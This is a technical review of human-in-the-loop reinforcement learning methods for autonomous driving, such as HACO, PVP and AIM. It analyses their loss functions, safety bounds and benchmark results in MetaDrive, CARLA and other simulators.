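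Li and colleagues chose the cosine because people react late. Suppose the agent drifts towards the edge of the road and starts to correct itself just as the human grabs the wheel. A constant cost of 1 would penalise the correction, whereas the cosine cost is close to 0 because the agent and the human are both steering back.

The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover because the agent's action at that step prompted the takeover. After that, the human's driving determines the car's position, and the agent's proposals have no effect on it. Applying the cost at every step would also penalize a three-second takeover up to 30 times as much as a momentary one, although the human decides how long to keep control.

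The intervention value has a version of the problem that ruled out the −1 reward. The cost is assigned to the agent's proposed action, but the next state in memory results from the human's action. If HACO pairs the two, as the formulas suggest, the estimate covers the takeover and what happens after the human rescues the car, but not what would have happened without the takeover.

### A bound on danger during training

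The appendix to the HACO paper contains a theorem about how much danger the supervised car meets during training. An unsafe step is one that leads to an unsafe state, and V_b is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps under the mixed policy. The theorem uses three quantities:

- ε: the highest probability, in any state, that the human's action is unsafe;
- κ: a limit on the unsafe actions that the human fails to stop;
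- K′: the size of the set of actions the human would tolerate, in the state where that set is largest. With two controls that run from −1 to 1, K′ is at most 4.

The printed result is

V_b ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · [ε + κ + γε²/(1 − γ) · K′].

The line just before it in the proof reads

V_b ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) · [κ + γε/(1 − γ) · K′].

Collecting terms in this line gives the printed result with ε in place of ε². The difference is large. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and K′ = 1, the two versions are

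- with ε²: 100 × (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.21;
- with ε: 100 × (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.099) = 10.1.

If every step were unsafe, V_b would be 100, so a value of 0.21 corresponds to about one unsafe step in 480, and 10.1 to one in ten. The square on ε is almost certainly a slip, because Peng and colleagues had proved the corresponding bound for Expert Guided Policy Optimization in nearly the same steps, and their final bound has ε unsquared.

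Another gap in the proof is that it twice removes the agent's policy from an integral over actions, which is valid only if π_n(a | s) never exceeds 1. For continuous actions, π_n is a probability density and can be much larger than 1. For example, a policy that is uniform over a square with sides of 0.1 has a density of 100 there.

A simpler argument avoids both problems. Redefine κ as the highest probability, in any state, that the agent proposes an unsafe action and the human lets it pass. At each step, the executed action is then unsafe with probability at most ε + κ, because the error has to come either from the human's driving or from a missed takeover. Adding up the discounted steps gives

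V_b ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

which is 0.2 for the numbers above. The printed bound happens to give nearly the right answer, although its own derivation does not support it.

The assumptions are a bigger concern than the algebra. ε has to hold in every state, including those the agent's mistakes lead to. If the agent brings the car to within 10 metres of a stopped lorry at full speed, no human action is safe and ε is 1. The assumption therefore requires the human to take over before a crash becomes unavoidable.

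The theorem covers only the human and the agent together during training. The tests measure how safely the policy drives alone, which the theorem does not cover.

### The MetaDrive test

Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested it, without a human, on 50 others. A drive ended if the car left the road. During training, the supervisor rested their hands on a Logitech steering wheel, pressed a paddle beside it to take over, then drove with the wheel and pedals. The published code, decisionforce's *HACO*, hides the simulator's reward from the agent.

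The comparison covered four families of methods. SAC and PPO learned from MetaDrive's reward, with crashes either penalised in that reward or subject to a separate limit. Constrained policy optimisation, another reinforcement learning method, also had a crash limit. Behaviour cloning, CQL and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) used about an hour of recorded human driving. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the agent's driving from the human's, and the agent practises until the network can no longer distinguish them. HG-DAgger and IWR, the earlier takeover methods, combined recorded driving with live corrections.

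| Method | Steps of data | Crashes in training | Test success rate | Crashes per test journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% ± 4 | 0.79 |
| SAC, crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% ± 18 | 0.73 |
| SAC, crash limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% ± 29 | 0.72 |
| PPO, crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 69% ± 8 | 3.41 |
| PPO, crash limit | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 51% ± 17 | 1.18 |
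| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 21% ± 29 | 1.71 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| GAIL | 36,000, plus practice | 3,700 | 13% ± 3 | 4.42 |
| CQL | 36,000 | none | 11% ± 7 | 6.82 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | none | 1% ± 3 | 1.00 |

HACO's training took about 50 minutes. The human drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%), or roughly 14 minutes. The takeover rate fell during training, which is consistent with an improving agent, but a supervisor who became more tolerant would produce the same trend.

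HACO and the better version of SAC drove about equally well in the test. Their success rates differ by one percentage point and their crash rates by 0.06 per journey, both far less than the variation between runs. But SAC trained for a million steps, which is about 28 hours of driving and 33 times as much as HACO used. It also had 92 times as many crashes, mostly because it trained for longer. Per thousand steps, SAC averaged 2.8 crashes over its whole run, compared with 1.0 for HACO under human supervision. SAC's early driving was probably much worse than its average, and a real car would have to get through those early hours first.

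HG-DAgger and IWR also had very few training crashes, so the human was mainly responsible for safe training. HACO's own contribution was to learn a better policy from the corrections, with less human driving. It used no recorded driving, whereas HG-DAgger and IWR could not learn basic driving skills from 10,000 or 20,000 recorded steps. Li and colleagues therefore gave them 30,000, followed by four rounds of 5,000 steps with takeovers.

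Li and colleagues attribute HACO's advantage over the imitation methods to its long-term values and live corrections. Live corrections were not sufficient by themselves, since HG-DAgger also had them and reached only 4%. IWR did much better, which Li and colleagues attribute to the extra weight it gives to human steps, so imitation can work fairly well without long-term values. They did not test HACO without TD learning or without the entropy term, so the experiment does not measure how much either contributed.

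HACO still drove much worse than the human. It failed on about one journey in six, compared with one in 50 for the human, and crashed five times as often. Even its 83% success rate may overstate how well it drove, since a journey with a collision can count as a success.

Each experiment also had few runs and only one human supervisor. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times and the methods without live human supervision five times, but HG-DAgger and IWR only once. The 19-point gap between HACO and IWR would be convincing if IWR varied as little from run to run as HACO did, but three of the other methods varied by 18 points or more.

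To see what the critic had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car at many positions in four scenes and coloured each position by its proxy value. Values were very low around a vehicle merging into the car's lane and across a lane blocked by cones. In open junctions, where no lines mark the edge of the route, a band of low values formed a boundary. When the car could pass another vehicle on either side, the right-hand path had much higher values, which matched the human's preference. No reward in the simulator favours the right-hand side, so the critic must have learned this preference from the takeovers. Four chosen scenes can't show how reliable the values are elsewhere.

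### Removing parts of the method

Li and colleagues also changed one element at a time and retrained HACO with a human, once for each change:

| Version | Test success rate | Crashes per journey | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 83% | 0.79 | 349 |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 39.7% | 0.87 | 220 |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0% | 0.42 | 23 |
| No intervention cost | 0% | 1.07 | 85 |

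Without the intervention cost, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. This failure had been predicted, because driving off the road had always made the human take over, and no human was there in the test. Expert Guided Policy Optimization had failed in the same way when Peng and colleagues removed its limit on takeovers. Since the failure appeared in two different algorithms, one supervised by a neural network and the other by a person, the single HACO run is unlikely to have been a fluke.

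With a constant cost, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. Li and colleagues blame mistimed takeovers, which penalize good actions as well as bad ones until the agent can't tell how to drive. The average penalty may also have become much heavier, because the constant was 1, while the cosine cost is close to 0 when the agent and the human roughly agree. They did not try a smaller constant, so it is unclear how much of the cosine cost's benefit came from its shape and how much from a milder penalty.

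In the remaining experiment, the human took over less often but drove for longer each time, and the success rate fell by more than half. HACO counts a cost once per takeover, so ten takeovers of 3 steps provide ten times as many costs as one takeover of 30 steps. Short takeovers also return control to the agent early, which tests whether it can continue from there. The need for frequent takeovers conflicts with HACO's aim of sparing the human. The result also depends on the supervisor's habits, so two people with equal driving skill could train agents of very different quality.

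Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, extended HACO with another penalty, for actions likely to disturb the traffic behind the car. They too found frequent takeovers more effective. Their method reached a success rate of 85% ± 3 with 7,759 human steps out of 30,000. It disturbed the following traffic much less often than HACO did, but was not clearly safer or more successful.

They also report three new runs of HACO in the same simulator with a different supervisor. The success rate was 83% ± 7, with 30.05 crashes in training and 0.78 per test journey, compared with 83%, 30.14 and 0.79 originally. This agreement is surprisingly close, because crashes in training varied by about 11 from run to run, so two sets of three runs would normally differ by several crashes. Their results for constrained policy optimisation are identical to those of 2022 to the last digit, which suggests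 that they reused at least some of the older numbers. The new runs are therefore weaker confirmation than they first appear. A retest by Peng and colleagues also gave HACO much lower scores of 14% in MetaDrive and 40% in CARLA.

### An unseen town in CARLA

Li and colleagues trained HACO in CARLA's Town 1 and tested it in Town 2, which was made by hand. This is a different kind of test from MetaDrive's, where the same generator produces the training and test scenes. In CARLA, the agent had to learn to interpret the view from above while learning to drive.

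| Method | Training steps | Success rate in Town 2 | Safety violations in the test | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 8,000 | 35% | 11.84 | 1,579 |
| PPO | 500,000 | 35% | 80.84 | 1,591 |

HACO trained in ten minutes and matched PPO's success rate with about a sixtieth of the steps and a seventh of the violations. PPO learned from a reward based on speed and route completion, which may have encouraged it to drive through obstacles.

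Both agents failed on about two journeys in three. Li and colleagues do not report success rates in Town 1, so HACO may have lost much of its ability in the new town, or it may never have driven well in the old one. Ten minutes of training may also have been too short. PPO is a weak baseline because it did worse than SAC in MetaDrive, and the comparison includes no other method that learns from takeovers. The test shows that HACO can learn from images and that some of its skill carries over to an unfamiliar town, though how much is unclear from its 35% success rate.

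### Cautious driving

Li and colleagues observed that agents trained with HACO were more timid than agents trained with a reward, driving more slowly and giving way more often at junctions. They attribute this to the human's behaviour during takeovers. A person who takes control of a car in danger usually slows it down first, so the recorded corrections contain a lot of braking. The ranking part of the loss then places braking above whatever the agent was doing. Only takeovers prompted by slow driving would teach the agent to drive faster, and supervisors concentrating on safety may rarely make them.

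Li and colleagues give no average speeds, and the problem would not show up in the test reward. The reward they designed for MetaDrive rewards the car's current speed at every step, but a slower car takes proportionally more steps to finish the route. The total speed reward over a journey therefore depends on the distance covered, not the time taken.

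## 2023: bounded proxy values and a retest of the 2022 method

Like HACO, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) learns from human takeovers without a reward. The main change is that PVP gives each action a fixed proxy value as a target, whereas HACO only ranks the human's action above the agent's. On their project page, Peng and colleagues list the faults they wanted to correct in HACO: agents jittered and oscillated, forgot skills they had learned, and struggled with rare but crucial manoeuvres. PVP is also simpler than HACO, because it has no intervention cost, no critic to predict that cost and no entropy term.

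### One step of training

At each time step, PVP does the following:

1. The agent's policy outputs an action a_n.
2. The human either lets the agent drive or holds down a button and drives, which gives an action a_h.
3. If the agent drove, the algorithm stores the state, the agent's action and the next state in a "novice buffer". If the human drove, it stores the state, both actions and the next state in a "human buffer".
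4. It draws 100 stored steps at random, 50 from each buffer.
5. It updates the critic.
6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q values.

The critic's loss has two parts. One part applies only to the human buffer, where it labels the human's action +1 and the overridden action −1:

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The other part is TD learning without a reward. It applies to both buffers, and a is the action the car executed:

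[Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]².

The novice buffer contains no labels, but Peng and colleagues keep it because it records how the car responds to the controls and which driving the human accepted.

PVP samples equally from the two buffers to prevent forgetting. As the agent improves, takeovers become rare. If the human drove 5% of the stored steps, a uniform sample of 100 would contain about five human steps, whereas PVP always uses 50. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a journey, which takes only a moment and so fills very little of the memory. Without equal sampling, the agent sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) had used the same equal weighting for behaviour cloning.

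PVP's policy is also deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in the same state. HACO draws each action at random from a distribution, and human supervisors found such an agent tiring because its noisy actions were hard to monitor and correct. For driving, PVP builds on TD3, a standard deterministic actor-critic method. For tasks with a short list of possible actions, it uses deep Q-learning (DQN) without the usual random exploration. The agent therefore tries new actions only when its policy changes or the human takes it somewhere new.

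### What the squares add

Multiplying out the labelling part of the loss gives

2 · (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2.

The first term is twice HACO's ranking loss, and the two squares are new. In HACO, lowering the overridden action's value reduces the ranking loss no matter how low the value already is. In PVP, lowering it from −1 to −10 reduces the first term by 18 but raises the squares by 99. The total is smallest when the human's action has a value of 1 and the overridden action has a value of −1.

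TD learning can't push the values outside this range either. Let M be the highest value. The target for a step the agent drove is at most γM, and the value of a step the human drove settles between its label of 1 and a TD target of at most γM. Since γ is below 1, M can't exceed 1, and the same reasoning shows that no value can fall below −1. HACO's hidden reward of ½ per human step allows values of up to ½/(1 − 0.99) = 50, ignoring its entropy term. PVP's limits apply to the values that minimise the loss, and a neural network can still exceed these limits for actions it wasn't trained on.

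The difference between a label and a reward also explains why the +1 reward for human driving failed. Rewards add up, so a 30-step takeover would be worth about 26, and one that never ends 100. With PVP's labels, a takeover is worth about 1 however long it lasts.

### A worked example

The labels still leave some incentive to provoke takeovers, as a short calculation from PVP's formula shows. Suppose the car drifts to the right on a straight road, and γ is 0.99:

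- State 1: the car begins to drift, and the human allows it.
- State 2: the car approaches the edge, and the human still allows it.
- State 3: the car is about to leave the road. The agent would continue straight ahead, but the human takes over and steers left.

| State | Action | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steer left (human) | Label | 1 |
| 3 | Continue straight (overridden) | Label | −1 |
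| 2 | Keep drifting | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Begin to drift | 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.98 |

The drift caused the takeover, yet its two steps have almost the same value as the correction. The −1 does not affect earlier steps because the TD target uses the best action in state 3, which is the human's action.

TD3, however, replaces the maximum with the value of the action its current policy would choose. Early in training, the policy still continues straight ahead in state 3, so the values in states 2 and 1 are −0.99 and −0.98, which rightly discourages the drift. Once the policy has learned to steer left in state 3, these values rise to 0.99 and 0.98, so learning to recover from the drift removes the penalty for drifting.

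Whether the agent then prefers to drift depends on the value of steering back. If steering back in state 2 leads to a stretch where the next human-driven state is 200 steps away, its value is about 0.99²⁰¹, or 0.13, far below the 0.99 for drifting. But if the human has often driven normally along this road, each state on it has its own label, and the value of the human's action settles halfway between its label and its TD target, at about 0.99. A drift that leads to a takeover in ten steps has a value of only about 0.90, so staying in the lane is better.

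This may be why PVP works without an intervention cost, even though HACO failed completely when Li and colleagues removed its intervention cost. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two journeys entirely by themselves, which labels ordinary stretches of road as well as emergencies. They did not test PVP without these journeys. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem directly for robot arms by lowering the TD targets of the suspect steps before a takeover.

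Values also fade with distance from a label. They halve about every 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), or about seven seconds of driving in MetaDrive, and a label 500 steps away contributes less than 0.01. Where no label reaches, setting every value to 0 satisfies the TD formula exactly, because 0 = 0.99 × 0. Every action then has the same value, so the critic gives the policy no basis for choosing between them. Reaching the destination brings no reward, so if the last step of a journey has a target of 0, as is usual, a flawless journey far from any label has the same value as one that ends with the car off the road.

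### MetaDrive with a keyboard

In Peng and colleagues' main comparison in MetaDrive, the supervisors used a keyboard. A training run of 40,000 steps took about an hour.

| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test journey | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 30,000 | – | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 ± 9 | 0.90 ± 0.15 | 85.7% ± 4 |
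| PVP with MetaDrive's reward | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 0.77 | 75.5% |
| PVP without TD learning | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22.0% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 13.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| TD3, with the reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 ± 620 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 70% ± 9 |
| SAC, with the reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 ± 950 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 82% ± 18 |

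PVP needed about 24 minutes of human driving and had the highest success rate of any trained agent. TD3, the method PVP is built on, trained for 25 times as many steps and succeeded less often, but it crashed about half as many times per test journey. The SAC results match those in the HACO paper exactly, so they probably come from the older experiment.

Turning off TD learning cut the success rate from 85.7% to 22.0%, although the amount of human driving hardly changed. Li and colleagues had not run this test on HACO. The result is the best evidence so far that spreading values from takeovers to other states matters, and that copying the human's action in the takeover states is not enough. But the 22.0% figure, like every entry without a ± figure, appears to come from a single training run.

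Adding MetaDrive's reward lowered the success rate to 75.5%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another possible reason is that the reward and the labels use different scales. A car travelling at 36 km/h earns about 1 point of progress per step, so its discounted total approaches 100, while the labels push the value of the human's action towards 1. Unless the reward was scaled down, which the paper does not mention, the two parts of the loss contradict each other. However, this run had the lowest safety cost of the PVP versions in both training and testing.

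The human made training much safer overall, but not per step. PVP's safety cost was 1.9 per thousand steps in training, against an average of 1.7 for TD3 over its much longer run. As with SAC in the HACO comparison, TD3's early driving was probably much worse than its average. The recorded human driving had a cost of 1.3 per thousand steps, so even a person driving alone hit things fairly often.

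All these test results are for the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, which inflates them as it did in the IWR experiments. If 20 checkpoints each drove 50 test journeys and all had a true success rate of 80%, luck alone would raise the best one's measured rate to about 90%. The inflation is greatest for methods whose performance fluctuates. If the test scenes were also used to choose the checkpoint, as the description implies, they were not entirely held out.

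### CARLA and the effect of each component

In CARLA, the supervisors used a steering wheel, and the agents were trained and tested in the same town. All the takeover methods were trained for 24,000 steps. Route completion is the share of a route's length that the agent covered.

| Method | Human steps | Route completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 92% ± 5 | 73% ± 8 |
| IWR | 5,700 | 69% | 60% |
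| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 64% | 47% |
| HACO | 4,800 | 52% | 40% |
| HACO with a deterministic policy | 5,100 | 49% | 20% |
| Behaviour cloning | 5,000 | 42% ± 8 | 20% ± 10 |
| PVP with the environment's reward | 4,400 | 79% | 47% |
| PVP without the novice buffer | 4,200 | 71% | 33% |
| PVP without equal sampling | 2,800 | 62% | 33% |
| PVP with HACO's ranking loss | 8,000 | 62% | 27% |
| PVP with a random policy | 12,300 | 40% | 20% |

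TD3 and PPO never completed a route, even after a million steps.

The success rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each test consisted of 15 journeys. If so, PVP completed about 11 and IWR 9, a difference of two journeys. PVP's advantage in route completion is larger and therefore more convincing.

Every change to PVP reduced its success rate, and most of the drops are too large to be explained by one or two journeys. The most informative version replaced only the squared labels, using HACO's ranking loss instead, and kept equal sampling, the deterministic policy and the novice buffer. Its success rate fell to 27%, although the human drove more than with the full method. Its proxy values also grew much larger, and the values of the agent's proposed actions became hard to distinguish from those of the actions the car executed, whereas PVP's labels produced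 a clear gap between them. This is a single run, but it is more direct evidence for bounding the values than a comparison between PVP and HACO, which differ in several ways.

A stochastic policy was equally harmful. Supervisors reported that the agent oscillated and suddenly drove towards the side of the road, which made it hard to react in time. The supervisors drove almost twice as many steps as with the full method, and the resulting policy was still the worst of the PVP versions. But making HACO's policy deterministic did not improve it, so a steady agent alone is not enough.

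The poor result of the version without equal sampling is harder to interpret. Its human supervisor drove only 2,800 steps, less than half as many as with the full method, so the cause could be the different sampling, the smaller amount of human data or both.

Peng and colleagues also tested agents saved at different stages of CARLA training on a straight road, where the steering angle should stay close to zero. HACO's steering became less stable as training went on, while PVP's agents kept to the lane much better. A loss that keeps pushing values apart could produce this pattern, because more training makes the values more extreme.

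### Grand Theft Auto V and a task without driving

PVP also learned to drive in Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game, with a keyboard. It trained in two scenes with straight roads, turns and medium traffic, and was tested in a third. After 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them driven by the human, PVP could solve the task. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance.

This simulation runs at 30 steps a second, so the human drove for only 40 seconds in a session of 16 minutes. The higher rate also means that each label affects a shorter stretch of driving, because with the same discount of 0.99, a value halves in 2.3 seconds instead of seven. Testing in a single scene gives little evidence of how well the policy would drive elsewhere in the game, but the experiment shows that PVP can work in a world not built for research.

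In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, an agent has to find a door, open it and reach a destination in the next room. PVP solved the task, while ordinary DQN with a reward failed. The screen showed the supervisor the agent's proposed action before the agent carried it out, an advantage that is impossible in real-time driving.

### The supervisors' ratings

Peng and colleagues recruited five college students aged 20 to 30, all with a driving licence and experience of video games. Each practised with every control device and environment until they had completed at least ten successful journeys. They then trained agents with the different methods in random order and rated each method from 1 to 5:

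| Question | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do what you intend? | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Does it learn fast and perform well? | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| How relaxed are you while training it? | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |

PVP scored highest on every question, though IWR was almost as relaxing. HACO was the most stressful method, even though participants thought it performed better than HG-DAgger. Its stress rating fits the complaints about random actions, since HACO is the only one of the four methods that deliberately explores at random.

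Five people are too few to represent drivers in general, and all of them were young and used to games. Some of the averages, such as 3.7 and 2.3, can't come from five whole-number ratings, so participants may have rated a method more than once, for example after each environment.

### HACO with three control devices

To test how well PVP works with different control devices, Peng and colleagues trained PVP and HACO in MetaDrive with a Logitech steering wheel, an Xbox gamepad and a keyboard. Each run lasted 40,000 steps. With the keyboard, HACO reached 13.9%, far below the 83% that Li and colleagues had reported for it a year earlier.

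| Device | Method | Human steps | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test journey | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 42 | 1.45 | 35.5% |
| Wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 12 | 1.54 | 80.8% |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 13.9% |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 76 | 0.90 | 85.7% |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 55 | 1.97 | 0.0% |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 21 | 1.31 | 92.0% |

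The 2023 paper attributes HACO's results to the inputs each device encourages. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limit, which produces the most extreme actions possible. Each key press changes the steering or acceleration by a small increment, so extreme actions are less common with a keyboard, and they are rarer still with a wheel. HACO doesn't limit its proxy values, so the values of extreme human actions keep rising and the policy quickly learns to copy those actions. An agent that steers as hard as possible soon needs another takeover, which is consistent with the human driving 71% of the time with the gamepad.

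The order of HACO's three results fits this explanation. PVP did best with the gamepad, so extreme inputs don't seem to harm a method with bounded values. But the explanation doesn't account for HACO's result with the wheel, because Li and colleagues had also used a Logitech wheel and their success rate was more than twice as high. Huang and colleagues reported 83% for HACO with a wheel, from 8,369 human steps, although they may have reused some older results.

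The two papers list different settings for HACO in MetaDrive:

| Setting | HACO in 2022 | HACO in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| "Temperature" of the ranking loss | 10 | 1 |
| Total training steps | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Human steps, with a wheel | 8,316 | 21,200 |
| Success rate, with a wheel | 83% | 35.5% |

The retest used batches an eighth of the size and a learning rate three times as high, so each update was noisier and larger. If both versions made one update per time step, the original also processed about six times as many stored steps. If the temperature multiplies the ranking loss, the human's preferences had a tenth of their original weight, and HACO's incentive for varied actions may have become relatively stronger. Any of these changes could make an agent less steady. Peng and colleagues do not report a run with the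 original settings, so the retest does not isolate the cause.

The supervisors may also have affected the results. When a person in the 2022 experiments took over less often but drove for longer each time, HACO's success rate was 39.7%, close to the 35.5% in the retest. Humans also did much more of the driving in the retest, 53% instead of 28%. Either longer takeovers or an agent that constantly needed help would explain that increase.

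How much better PVP is therefore depends on which HACO result is more typical. With a steering wheel, PVP succeeded on 80.8% of test journeys after 10,300 human steps, while the original HACO result was 83% after 8,316. PVP is no improvement by that comparison, and its advantage is clear only when the same team tested both methods.

A later experiment gave a similar ranking. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), real people trained both methods in MetaDrive for only 10,000 steps. PVP reached 46% ± 8 and HACO 11% ± 5, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when the agent is uncertain instead of letting the human decide when to step in, scored about the same as PVP, at 45% ± 4. HACO learned slowly under these conditions, but the result doesn't show whether it would have done much better with its original settings.

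### Assumptions about the human

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the supervised car does something the human does not want. If S is the expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training, then

S ≤ (κ + ε · ψ) / (1 − γ).

The quantities on the right are:

- κ: the probability per step that the agent takes an unwanted action and the human lets it pass;
- ε: the probability that the human's own action is unwanted;
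- ψ: the share of steps on which the human drives.

With ε = κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.37, as in the keyboard experiment, the bound is 100 × (0.001 + 0.00037) ≈ 0.14. This bound avoids the errors in HACO's theorem and is close to the simpler bound (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), which gives 0.2.

However, the factor ψ needs a stronger assumption than the one in the paper. The proof defines ε as an average over all states but then uses it for takeovers alone. People take over in the most difficult moments, when they are most likely to make mistakes. Suppose the human drives on 1% of steps, makes a mistake on one in ten of those and would make none on the other steps. Then ε is 0.1% and ε · ψ is 0.001%, but the human makes mistakes on 0.1% of all steps, 100 times as often. The bound is correct if ε is the human's error rate during takeovers.

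Like HACO's theorem, this one covers only training with a human present. It also assumes that the human rarely makes mistakes and rarely misses the agent's. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP assumes the human is attentive throughout training and always demonstrates good driving, and that it can't learn tasks people are unable to demonstrate. Their sessions lasted no more than an hour, with at least three hours of rest afterwards, so they did not test what happens when a supervisor gets tired. To handle bad demonstrations, they suggest adding a simple cost to the training environment and limiting how much of it the agent may incur. That would bring back part of the hand-written formula that PVP was designed to avoid.

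A supervisor's driving may need to be consistent as well as good. The published code, metadriverse's *pvp*, comes with advice that people whose MiniGrid experiments fail should demonstrate the same behaviour every time, such as moving anticlockwise around the room until they reach the door. The agent sees only a small area and has no memory, so it can't tell why the human went left one time and right another. The same problem could arise on the road. If a supervisor passes an obstacle on the left one day and overrides the agent for doing so the next, the same action is labelled +1 in one takeover and −1 in the other. With equal numbers of each label, the labelling loss is smallest at a value of 0, so the corrections cancel out.

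## 2025: getting more from each human correction

PVP needs a supervisor who watches every second of training, even though that person drove only 37% of the steps in the keyboard experiment. Three methods from 2025 try to reduce the supervisor's work. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) predicts when a person would take over and requests help only then. Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA) also requests help, but its agent does not copy the human's driving, which may be poor. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) still needs constant supervision, but it applies each correction to several states at once.

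### Earlier rules for requesting help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, defined the burden on a supervisor as

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers per journey, L is the time lost in switching control, and I is the number of steps the human drives each time. If switching costs 30 steps, ten takeovers of 2 steps cost 320 and two takeovers of 10 steps cost 80, although the human drives 20 steps in both cases. Rare, long takeovers are therefore easier on the human, whereas HACO learned best from frequent, short ones.

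*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same data. The novice drives only if the variance of the networks' actions is below a threshold χ and their average action is within a distance τ of the expert's. The variance tends to be higher in unfamiliar states. Menda and colleagues assume that experts stay away from danger, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. They acknowledge that this assumption fails where an expert must often pass close to danger, and they give no method for choosing χ and τ. Checking the distance to the expert's action requires an expert who is paying attention, so a version meant to spare the human that effort has to rely on the variance.

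ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of risk. A critic learns the discounted probability of reaching the goal, with a TD target of 1 at the goal and γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) elsewhere, and the risk is 1 minus this value. The supervisor chooses an acceptable share of steps on which the algorithm can request help, such as 1%. The algorithm then requests help in any state whose novelty or risk is in the top 1% of states visited so far.

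In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 73 times out of 100 and HG-DAgger 57 times. But the human controlled the robot for 44 steps per training episode with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the extra data may explain part of the gap. Ten people also each supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, though a car in traffic, unlike a robot arm, can't wait while its supervisor is busy.

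The risk estimate also works poorly for long journeys. For a car 400 steps from its destination, the discounted probability of arrival is at most 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.02, so the estimated risk is about 0.98 even for a perfect driver. The start of a long journey therefore looks riskier than a dangerous junction near the end.

### Predicting when a person would take over

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, turned PVP's labels round to make a request rule. In AIM, a high proxy value means that a person would probably take over. The critic minimises

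E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²],

where a_h is the human's recorded action and a_r is the action the agent's current policy would choose in the same state. The factor f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² exceeds a limit ε and 0 otherwise. The human's action thus gets a label of −1, and the agent's gets +1 as long as the two differ enough. Because AIM recalculates a_r at every update, the +1 label disappears once the agent has learned to act like the human.

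PVP's reward-free TD loss then spreads these values to states without labels. As printed, its target still uses the maximum over next actions. Since a high value now signals a takeover, the maximum selects the worst next action available, even if the agent would never choose it. Using the current policy's action, as TD3 does, would give a more sensible forecast.

Training then runs as follows:

1. The expert watches the first two journeys and takes over when necessary.
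2. AIM trains its critic on these data and sets ε to the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the expert's.
3. It sets the request threshold β so that 5% of the steps the agent has driven so far have a higher value.
4. The agent drives until Q(s, a_r) exceeds β. The expert then drives until the two actions differ by no more than ε.
5. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from the expert's steps, and AIM updates the critic and β.

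If the agent has driven 1,000 steps, β lies just below the 50th-highest value. As the agent improves, the values fall and β falls with them, so 5% of the stored steps are always above it. Requests become rarer only if the agent's recent driving avoids the kinds of state that make up this 5%. ThriftyDAgger also sets its thresholds this way, but AIM ranks a different quantity.

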